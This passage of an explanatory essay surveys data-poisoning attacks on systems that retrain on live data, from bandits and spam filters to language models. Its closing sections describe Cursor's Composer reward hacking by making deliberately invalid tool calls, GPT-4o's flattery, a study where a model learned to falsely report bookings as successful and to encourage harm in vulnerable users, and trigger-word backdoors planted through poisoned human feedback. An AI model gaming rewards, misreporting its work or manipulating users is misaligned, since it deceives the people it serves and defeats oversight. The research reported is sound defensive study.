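The difficulty of the task matters as much as the filter. Wang and colleagues compared two tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones and the learner's only filter is a size limit.

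In the easy task, each input is either +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every honest example contains everything the learner needs, so honest examples quickly undo the damage from poisoned ones, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10 per cent of honest examples. In the hard task there are 10,000 features, and each honest example carries information about only one of them. The attacker can, with a probability above 99 per cent, cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. A given feature comes up about once in 10,000 honest examples, and in that time the attacker can add 1,000 poisoned ones, each of which can mislead the learner about many features at once.

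An assistant that handles complaints about thousands of products may be closer to the hard task, since it learns little about lamps from an honest complaint about a kettle. The experiments support the general pattern. When a tenth of the stream was poisoned, errors were lowest on a medical dataset with nine features and highest on a film-review dataset with 100. On the reviews, attacks on weakly defended learners caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. The best filters usually accepted between 70 and 90 per cent of the stream. Stricter filters discarded too many clean examples, which slowed the learning that would have repaired the damage.

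### Steering a learner that experiments

In all these cases, data arrive whatever the learner does. Many products instead learn only about the options they choose to try. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler choosing among several machines learns about a machine's payouts only by playing it. Likewise, the shop's assistant might offer a refund, a replacement or a voucher for each cracked kettle and learn only how the customer rates that offer. Regret here is a running total over all rounds, whereas Jin and Lee's measure is an average.

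Good bandit algorithms try every option at first and then concentrate on the one with the best results. *ε*-greedy usually picks the option with the highest average rating so far and occasionally picks one at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average of options it has rarely tried. With honest ratings, the regret of such algorithms can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

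*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that this efficiency helps an attacker. The attacker wants the algorithm to favour an inferior option, sees each choice and its rating, and can change the rating before the algorithm receives it. Raising the inferior option's ratings would mean changing a rating in almost every round. Lowering its rivals' ratings takes far fewer changes, because the algorithm soon chooses those rivals only rarely. The total change the attacker has to make grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million roughly doubles it.

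In a simulation with two options, an attack raised the number of rounds in which *ε*-greedy chose the worse one from 6 to 9,994 out of 10,000. UCB chose the worse option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it. An algorithm that rarely tries options that look bad has few chances to discover that their ratings were false.

The attacker in these simulations is unusually powerful because it can intercept other people's ratings and lower them by any amount. A customer could only submit false ratings of their own. Jun and colleagues note that a scale with fixed ends, such as one to five stars, would need a new analysis. More recent work, such as *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), considers attackers who add fake data, which is closer to what a group of dishonest customers could do.

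### Damage in proportion to the corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents an algorithm that limits the damage from dishonest ratings when most ratings are honest. One of its examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a company's advertisement and never clicks on it. The advertisement then appears unattractive, so the advertising platform shows a competitor's instead.

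Ordinary algorithms are vulnerable because they base most of their decisions on a short initial phase. Some try all the options in turn and permanently drop any that appear worse. False ratings in the early rounds can make such an algorithm drop the best option, and every choice it makes after that is worse than the one it dropped.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learner at different speeds. In each round, the algorithm randomly selects one copy to make the choice and receive the rating. The slow copies are selected less often, so they receive fewer false ratings. If an attacker submits 100 false ratings, for example, a copy that handles 1 per cent of the rounds receives about one. The fast copies find a good option quickly when the data are clean. When a slow copy has enough evidence to drop an option, the faster ones must drop it too.

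The resulting guarantee depends on the total corruption, which is also called *C* but has nothing to do with the attacker's cost in the earlier formulas. In each round, take the largest change the attacker makes to the rating of any option, and add these changes up over all rounds. If ratings run from 0 to 1, turning fifty ratings from 1 to 0 gives *C* = 50. With *K* options and *T* rounds, the expected regret against any fixed option is at most of the order of

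log(*KT*) × the sum of (*K* × *C* + log *T*) / Δ

where the sum runs over the inferior options and Δ is how much worse each is than the best one on average. With no corruption, this is close to the usual guarantee for honest data, apart from an extra logarithmic factor. Regret then rises in a straight line as *C* increases, and the algorithm does not need to know *C* in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that the straight-line increase is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps the best possible performance on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their method, again without requiring the learner to know how much corruption to expect.

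A more cautious designer could use an algorithm that assumes an opponent chooses every rating. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the regret of an algorithm that trusts the ratings can grow with the logarithm. After a million rounds, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so full caution adds a lot of regret when most customers are honest.

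The guarantee limits damage in proportion to the corruption but does not prevent it. If a gang supplies a constant share of the ratings, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and so does the limit on regret. Average regret then might not fall, so the learner may never qualify as antifragile by Jin and Lee's definition.

Total corruption, *C*, also limits how far a poisoned record can mislead the shop. Lykouris and colleagues calculate regret from the altered ratings. The attacker can change the total rating for any option by at most *C*, and the total for the algorithm's own choices by at most *C*, so recorded and true regret differ by at most 2*C*. A small amount of corruption therefore cannot hide a large failure, but a gang that keeps altering ratings can build up enough corruption to hide one.

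The two analyses count changes differently, which also explains how this guarantee can coexist with the attack on UCB that needs few changes. Jun and colleagues count only the ratings that the attacker actually changes. In the model behind the guarantee, the attacker has to prepare changes for every option before knowing which one the algorithm will choose, and the largest prepared change counts toward *C* even if the algorithm chooses something else. An attacker who prepares to mark down refunds in every round would therefore add to *C* even in the many rounds when the assistant offers a voucher. *C* can then grow in proportion to *T*, in which case the guarantee gives no useful protection.

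### From ratings to human preferences

Researchers have extended corruption-robust bandits to other kinds of feedback. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) deals with ranked lists, such as search results, where a user reads down the page and clicks the first attractive item. It also cites work from 2021 on duelling bandits, in which the learner finds out only which of two options won. This is closer to how people often judge language models' answers, by choosing the better of two.

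Applying the guarantees to such models is harder than changing the form of the feedback. In the basic bandit problem, the options are few and separate, so a false rating for refunds doesn't affect the estimate for vouchers. In linear bandits, which researchers have also studied under corruption, options share features, so a rating for one affects the estimates for others. A language model's answers share far more, so a false rating can affect more of them.

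The guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues also assumes that each option's honest ratings come from a fixed distribution, although people's preferences change. Any departure from that distribution counts as corruption, even if nobody intends harm. One of their examples is a restaurant that becomes less pleasant because of construction work next door. Discounting the bad reviews makes sense if the work lasts a few weeks, but if the noise is permanent, a recommendation system that discounts them may keep sending people there.

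## Filters and classifiers that retrain on live traffic

Security software has dealt with both lasting change and deliberate corruption in its data for longer than most learning systems. Spammers and virus writers keep changing their methods, so filters have to retrain, and much of the new training data comes from the attackers themselves. Researchers were already measuring the consequences in 2006.

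### Worms that mislead with true examples

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Defenders can block it with a signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies its traffic. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, their own system for generating signatures automatically.

Polygraph starts from samples of traffic that another program has sorted into worm and harmless. In one version, the signature is the set of byte strings that every worm sample contains. Any string missing from even one worm sample is dropped, so the set shrinks as samples arrive. A worm can scramble most of its contents, but it needs certain strings to exploit the software flaw through which it spreads, so eventually only those strings should remain in the signature.

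The attacker pads the worm with strings it does not need. Suppose the first copies all carry the same 400 useless strings, so the signature requires all 400. Later copies leave one out and no longer match. When the learner catches one of these and corrects the signature, the next copies leave out another. Every training sample is a worm, so checking the labels would reveal no errors.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines. The learner monitored 1,000 network addresses and distributed each new signature instantly. Without the padding, the learner needed five samples and the worm infected 4,990 machines, compared with 330,000 when the padding was used.

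A simpler attack does not require the worm's author to follow the signature updates. Each copy carries each of *α* useless strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, a string is still in the signature only if all *s* samples happened to contain it, so about *α* × *p*^*s* useless strings remain. A new copy matches only if it has all of them, and the signature therefore misses a share

*F* = 1 − *p*^(*α p*^*s*)

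of new copies. With 400 strings and *p* = 0.995, about 242 useless strings remain after 100 samples, and the signature misses 70 per cent of new copies. Newsome and colleagues also padded a real exploit, gave it to Polygraph and measured miss rates that agreed with the formula. Hamsa, a competing system that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms, missed only 5 per cent under the same conditions.

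Another version of Polygraph scores strings by how much more often they occur in worms than in harmless traffic. It resists padding, but an attacker can still mislead it by taking strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests and putting some of them in each copy of the worm. Those legitimate requests contain all of the strings, so they score higher than the worm does. The learner must then either block them or let every copy of the worm through, and more samples do not help.

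Newsome and colleagues recommended running the vulnerable software and observing which bytes cause the break-in. The software flaw determines those bytes, so the attacker cannot choose them freely. This evidence is harder to collect because each monitoring point has to run the vulnerable program.

### Blocking legitimate mail

SpamBayes, a free spam filter, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores to mark each message as legitimate, spam or unsure. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send messages, which enter the training data correctly labelled as spam.

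If a spam filter trains on attack messages full of ordinary words, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues built their attack messages from the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussions. When these messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. This is an availability attack, since at that error rate most users would be better off without the filter.

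The figure of 1 per cent understates the attacker's contribution, however, because each attack message was very long. When attack messages made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

A targeted version of the attack needs fewer words. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing its competitors' names and products, so that the filter learns to hide their bids. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages. With 300 attack messages and an attacker who guessed only 30 per cent of each target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

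They also tried two defences. The first rejected training messages that measurably reduced accuracy. It caught every message stuffed with common words, but it failed against the targeted attack because the harm falls on a message that has not yet arrived. The second adjusted the filter's thresholds after each retraining. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but marked almost all spam as unsure, leaving users to sort it themselves.

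Spammers seem to have had little interest in this kind of attack. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) pointed out that a very similar attack had been public for four years and that he had not seen spammers use it. This is one person's observation, but it fits spammers' incentives. A spammer earns money when mail gets through, and making a filter block legitimate mail helps only if the user then switches the filter off.

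Attackers have tried to make Gmail's filter accept spam instead. Gmail lets users report that a message in the spam folder is not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, describes spammers doing this with huge numbers of their own messages. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers supplied labels as well as messages, which the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' work could not do.

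Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts succeeded, so they are evidence of what attackers try but not of how much damage results. He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute and comparing each new classifier with the previous one before release. He also warns that attackers use feedback to harm legitimate content. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app-store rankings.

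### Changing what counts as normal

Some detectors learn what normal activity looks like, without any examples of attacks, and raise an alarm when something departs from it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied one that monitors the main links of a large network for denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic intended to put a service out of action.

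The detector measures the volume of traffic on every link. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation. It raises an alarm if the current traffic differs too much from every combination of these patterns.

The attacker in this study controls one entry point to the network and plans to send a flood along a particular route. In the week before the flood, while the detector collects its next training data, the attacker adds traffic that rises and falls sharply along that route. Because PCA picks out variation, the retrained detector treats these swings as normal, and the later flood no longer stands out.

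Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The unpoisoned detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. The attacker in these tests could see the existing traffic at the entry point and added most when it was already heavy. Adding traffic at random was less effective.

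An attacker with more time can improve the odds of evading detection by adding traffic gradually. When the extra traffic increased by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The group's paper from the following year, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, calls this the "Boiling Frog" approach and reports that a moderately longer attack needs much less added traffic. The detector shifts with its data, much like the moving-centre detector in Kloft and Laskov's analysis.

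Slow poisoning is also a problem for Bursztein's advice to compare each classifier with its predecessor, because each week's classifier may differ only slightly from the last even if the total change is large. Comparing it with a much older version would show the change more clearly, but would also show the effects of every legitimate change in traffic since then.

Giving the detector more patterns did not protect it. In later tests, the researchers replaced PCA with a similar method that is less sensitive to extreme values, and the new detector resisted the poisoning.

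### Labels from antivirus products

The clearest case of damage outside a laboratory happened at Microsoft. Antivirus companies receive too many new files for staff to examine, and each piece of malware circulates only briefly, so the companies generate many signatures automatically. They also exchange samples and use one another's verdicts as evidence.

On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated antivirus systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products look for. The systems classified the files as malicious and wrote signatures that also matched genuine software. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to identify three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the error affected hundreds of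 thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

In slides for a conference talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the two Microsoft researchers reported about 300 crafted files (Batchelder and Jia, 2013). The attacker had submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products and shares the results. Several companies passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. About 2,000 more junk files followed, starting in late April, and almost caused another false detection.

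Two crafted files even reached the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that evaluates antivirus products. A company that had wrongly learned to detect them would have scored higher as a result. Poisoned data had entered both the training data and the data used to measure performance, as it did for the shop that calculated regret from the gang's false claims.

A later incident involved real malware. *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of a single file and submitted them to VirusTotal within a short time. Some variants would not run, but the platform still classified them as members of the family. The entry records no measured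 harm to any detector.

Companies and researchers also use antivirus verdicts as labels to train machine-learning detectors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that this makes the detectors vulnerable even to attackers who know nothing about them.

Attackers can exploit a difference between the antivirus products that label training files and the detectors that learn from those labels. Antivirus products rely heavily on short, specific byte patterns, whereas the detectors usually rely on broader properties of a file, such as its structure or overall byte distribution. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while barely affecting the properties the detector uses. If an attacker alters a piece of malware so that antivirus products label it harmless, the detector trains on a file that closely resembles the original malware but is labelled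 "harmless". After enough such examples, it accepts the original too. The reverse attack makes a detector reject a competitor's harmless program.

Yang and colleagues collected about 241,000 Windows files and trained eight types of detector. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added as many as 100 altered copies of each to the training data. In one set of tests, Microsoft Defender supplied all the labels. In the other, the labels came from 13 antivirus products, and a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed. The table shows how often the retrained detectors misclassified the original targets.

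| Altered copies per target | Share of all training data | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 98% | 92% |
| 100, with one of six defences | – | 89–93% | 82–87% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that 100 copies are only 0.06 per cent of the training data. That is the share for one target, while all 60 together needed 3.7 per cent. But an attacker may care about only one file. When the researchers poisoned the data for the well-known ransomware WannaCry, 100 copies were enough to get it past all eight detectors.

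On ordinary files, the detectors' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 points from 97.43 per cent. A company that checked only overall accuracy would probably release the poisoned detector.

The six defences included the Slab filter, which had done best in Wang and colleagues' tests of online learners. Most of the defences look for unusual training examples, and these altered files are not unusual. Requiring agreement among 13 products helped only a little because the attacker could combine the changes needed to deceive each product.

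The experiment is less conclusive about VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 products. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless files, and the average number of products that flagged them rose from 0 to about 26. Dataset builders often treat 10 detections as enough to call a file malicious, so getting a harmless program labeled malicious appears practical. For 30 altered pieces of malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, which is still above that threshold.

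The success rates also depend on the victim collecting all the attacker's files. A company that removed near-duplicates would keep far fewer than 100 copies of each target, and the attack worked only a little more than half the time with five copies. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting similar files and recording where each one came from, but did not test either measure.

### Adapting to each batch

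The systems described so far usually retrain over days or weeks, but some classifiers adapt as they answer. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on images taken in snow, and there may be no time to label new examples. Test-time adaptation lets the classifier adjust to each batch of unlabelled inputs before predicting. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that adapted models usually do better than fixed ones when conditions change, in tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects and understanding documents.

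Most methods do this through batch normalisation, a step inside many image classifiers. The classifier computes a large number of features for each image. For each feature *z*, it subtracts a mean *μ* and divides by a standard deviation *σ*:

*z*′ = (*z* − *μ*) / *σ*

A fixed classifier uses values of *μ* and *σ* from its training data, while an adapting one calculates them from the current batch. If snow raises a brightness feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the batch's mean removes the change.

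The result for each image now depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a batch contains 19 ordinary images, whose values for some feature average 0, and one malicious image with a value of 40. The batch mean is 40/20 = 2. An ordinary image with a value of 1 should be above average, but subtracting the batch mean changes its value to −1. By shifting many features at once, an attacker can cause somebody else's image to be misclassified without altering it.

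Many methods also update some of the model's weights. They may train the model to be more confident about the batch, or use its own predictions as labels. These methods lack the learning loop's admission step and use the model to evaluate its own answers.

Wu and colleagues attacked six methods. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of artificially degraded photographs, they made 5 per cent of each batch malicious. More than 92 per cent of the time, this gave one image they had not tampered with a wrong label of their choice. Like poisoning, the attack changes the results other people receive, but its effect ends with the batch if the classifier only recalculates its means and standard deviations. The effect can persist if the method also updates weights.

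This attacker had unusual access, as a malicious insider might. It knew the model's weights and could read the honest images in the batch. Wu and colleagues tested defences that combined a base model trained to resist manipulated images with more cautious estimates of *μ* and *σ*. One estimate mixes in the values from the original training data, which the attacker cannot affect. This made the attack less effective, but a classifier that relies more on its old values also adapts less to new conditions.

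Later researchers assumed the attacker had less access. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) used substitute models to design malicious inputs, then sent them to the real target. The inputs substantially degraded the performance of four adaptation methods, though it eventually recovered. Training the models on manipulated inputs prevented the damage but made them less accurate and increased the computation needed to train them.

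*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that a realistic attacker cannot see other users' inputs or the current weights, since the model updates on the provider's servers. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) placed similar limits on an attacker targeting models that adapt across many users' devices. The attack still worked, though it did less damage than one with full access. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice because it aims to misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger and keep other predictions looking normal. The attack amounts to planting a backdoor after release, without access to the original training data.

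### Why these systems still retrain

Of these cases, only Microsoft's false detections involved poisoning that caused measured harm to real users. The Gmail and VirusTotal cases provide evidence of attempts, but not of their effects. The attacks on Polygraph, SpamBayes, the network detector and test-time adaptation took place in experiments or simulations, as did the retraining in Yang and colleagues' study.

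The scarcity of field cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Microsoft's customers noticed the problem because their antivirus program started rejecting ordinary printer software. A detector that had learned to ignore one piece of malware but otherwise worked normally would show no such obvious sign.

Operators keep retraining because a fixed filter becomes less useful as its opponents change. In Newsome and colleagues' simulation, even the misled learner eventually stopped the worm after it had infected a third of the vulnerable machines. Without a learner, the worm would have infected nearly all of them. The poisoned SpamBayes, however, was worse than no filter, because it misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

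Microsoft kept its automation after the attack but changed what counted as evidence. It added checks for crafted files, stopped giving automatic credit for some detections and began asking partners to state where their samples came from. Batchelder and Jia's reasons for automating still applied. There was too much malware to analyse by hand, and it stopped circulating too soon to wait for analysts.

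## Language models trained on user behaviour and ratings

Makers of coding assistants also train on live data, but for a different reason from antivirus companies. They can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but they can't simulate the programmer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, therefore trains its models on how customers react to them.

### What live training gains

Cursor began with Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Tab improves through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If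 the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above a quarter and making none otherwise. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

The method needs fresh data because users' reactions show how to improve the version of the model they reacted to. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can calculate the next update. For Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, each round took one and a half to two hours.

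*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

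Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish sample sizes or the underlying rates. But the results come from people doing their own work, so they are better evidence for learning in use than the simulations that advocates of antifragility mostly rely on.

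### Reward hacks as bug reports

A model trained on rewards may find ways to score well without doing the job better, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor found two cases in Composer.

Cursor's model Composer reads files and uses the terminal through formatted commands called tool calls. Cursor's software discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied poisoning by deletion, where an attacker removes training data instead of adding it. Composer's invalid calls had a similar effect without an attacker, because they kept its failures out of the training data. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

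In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That suits Tab because Cursor wants it to stay silent when unsure, but an agent that keeps asking questions does not get the work done. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward; otherwise, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

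Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but in live use, people with work to finish will object. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training system. This resembles the slow loop that Jin and Lee propose, in which developers correct their beliefs when something surprises them.

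The argument works for failures that somebody notices. It also assumes that the reward measures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. But users can be satisfied with a bad result. If Composer writes code that runs correctly but has a security hole, the programmer may keep it, and the edit will count as a success. The argument also doesn't cover users who deliberately give misleading reactions. A customer who keeps bad code to poison the training data produces the same record as one who likes the code.

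### Honest ratings and a flattering model

OpenAI discovered in April 2025 that honest ratings can also make a model behave worse. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, so how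 much the ratings contributed is uncertain. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people who press a thumbs-up button was likely to do well on this test. Genuine ratings therefore distorted both the training and the measure of success, as the gang's forged claims did at the shop.

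OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Consistent with Cursor's argument, live use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, but only after the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI later added sycophancy to its pre-release checks and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

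### Learning whom to manipulate

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious because it affected so many conversations. A model that misbehaved only with the few users who reward misbehaviour would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings could produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO suits this feedback because it needs only a rating for each answer, whereas many other methods need people to compare two answers to the same question.

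In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though they contradicted the model's safety training.

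Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2 per cent of users did, and gave the model some background on each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2 per cent and to behave properly with everyone else. This is in effect a backdoor triggered by a user's character, though nobody planted it. The honest ratings of the other 98 per cent did not prevent it, because the model could tell the two groups apart and get the highest reward from each by treating them differently.

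Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Reading the model's written reasoning did not help much either, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether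 bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The study's obvious weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues accept that some of their simulated ratings are unrealistic, particularly those of users who take up a harmful habit and then rate the conversation more highly. The behaviour also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters would be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

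Williams and colleagues also suggest that users could use their ratings to train a model to behave badly towards people with a particular profile. They did not test this, but other researchers have studied people who deliberately give false ratings.

### Poisoned human feedback

The early work on false ratings concerned paid annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained on many questions to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

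*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest annotator writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger word and always prefers the more harmful answer. The annotator aims to produce a model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies with any that contain the trigger.

Poisoning only 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, about 212 in all, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy in recognising the safer answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

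Getting the backdoor into the language model itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt around 5 per cent of the comparisons. In the final stage of training, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator influences the result only indirectly. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotator's requests in that stage. The attacker needed less poisoned data when training lasted longer or when the attack targeted only one harmful topic.

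One comparison in twenty is a large share for a single annotator to control in a professional labelling operation, so RLHF looked fairly resistant to false ratings. A single customer with a thumbs-up button seemed even less of a threat.

### What one user can teach

When a model learns from user ratings, users choose the questions and the ratings, but the model writes the answers. A user who wants to teach it a falsehood must therefore first get the model to state it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that this restriction gives less protection than it appears to.

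Their attack relies on randomness in a model's answers. The attacker words a prompt so that the model is about equally likely to give the true answer or the false one, then rewards the false one whenever it appears. This balance matters because a user can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives has little effect. Training then makes the false answer more likely, and the change can carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject that contain none of the attacker's wording. When Hillel and colleagues prompted GPT-5 in this way, it gave the attacker's answer 43 per cent of the time, so capable models can also be made to produce false answers for an attacker to reward, though they did not train GPT-5 on the results.

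The researchers ran the training experiments on models with 7 billion parameters, mainly Zephyr. The usual dataset had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers assembled this dataset themselves instead of collecting it from a running service. They tried to teach the model about invented animals, to make it treat false financial news as true, and to make it write code that skips a security check on internet connections.

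They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer when it chose from set options and when it answered freely. The table shows results for KTO, except in the last row, which is for DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| What the attacker taught | Poisoned examples | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
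| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, at high volume | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Invented animals, with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The 65 per cent figure comes from a version of the attack that included the question the attacker wanted to influence, and the 51 per cent figure from one that did not. Each multiple-choice question about the animals offered one true statement and one false one, so guessing would give the false one half the time. A rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore means that the model no longer chose the true statement more often than chance, and only the stronger attack made it choose the false one clearly more often. In every case the model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about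 the same.

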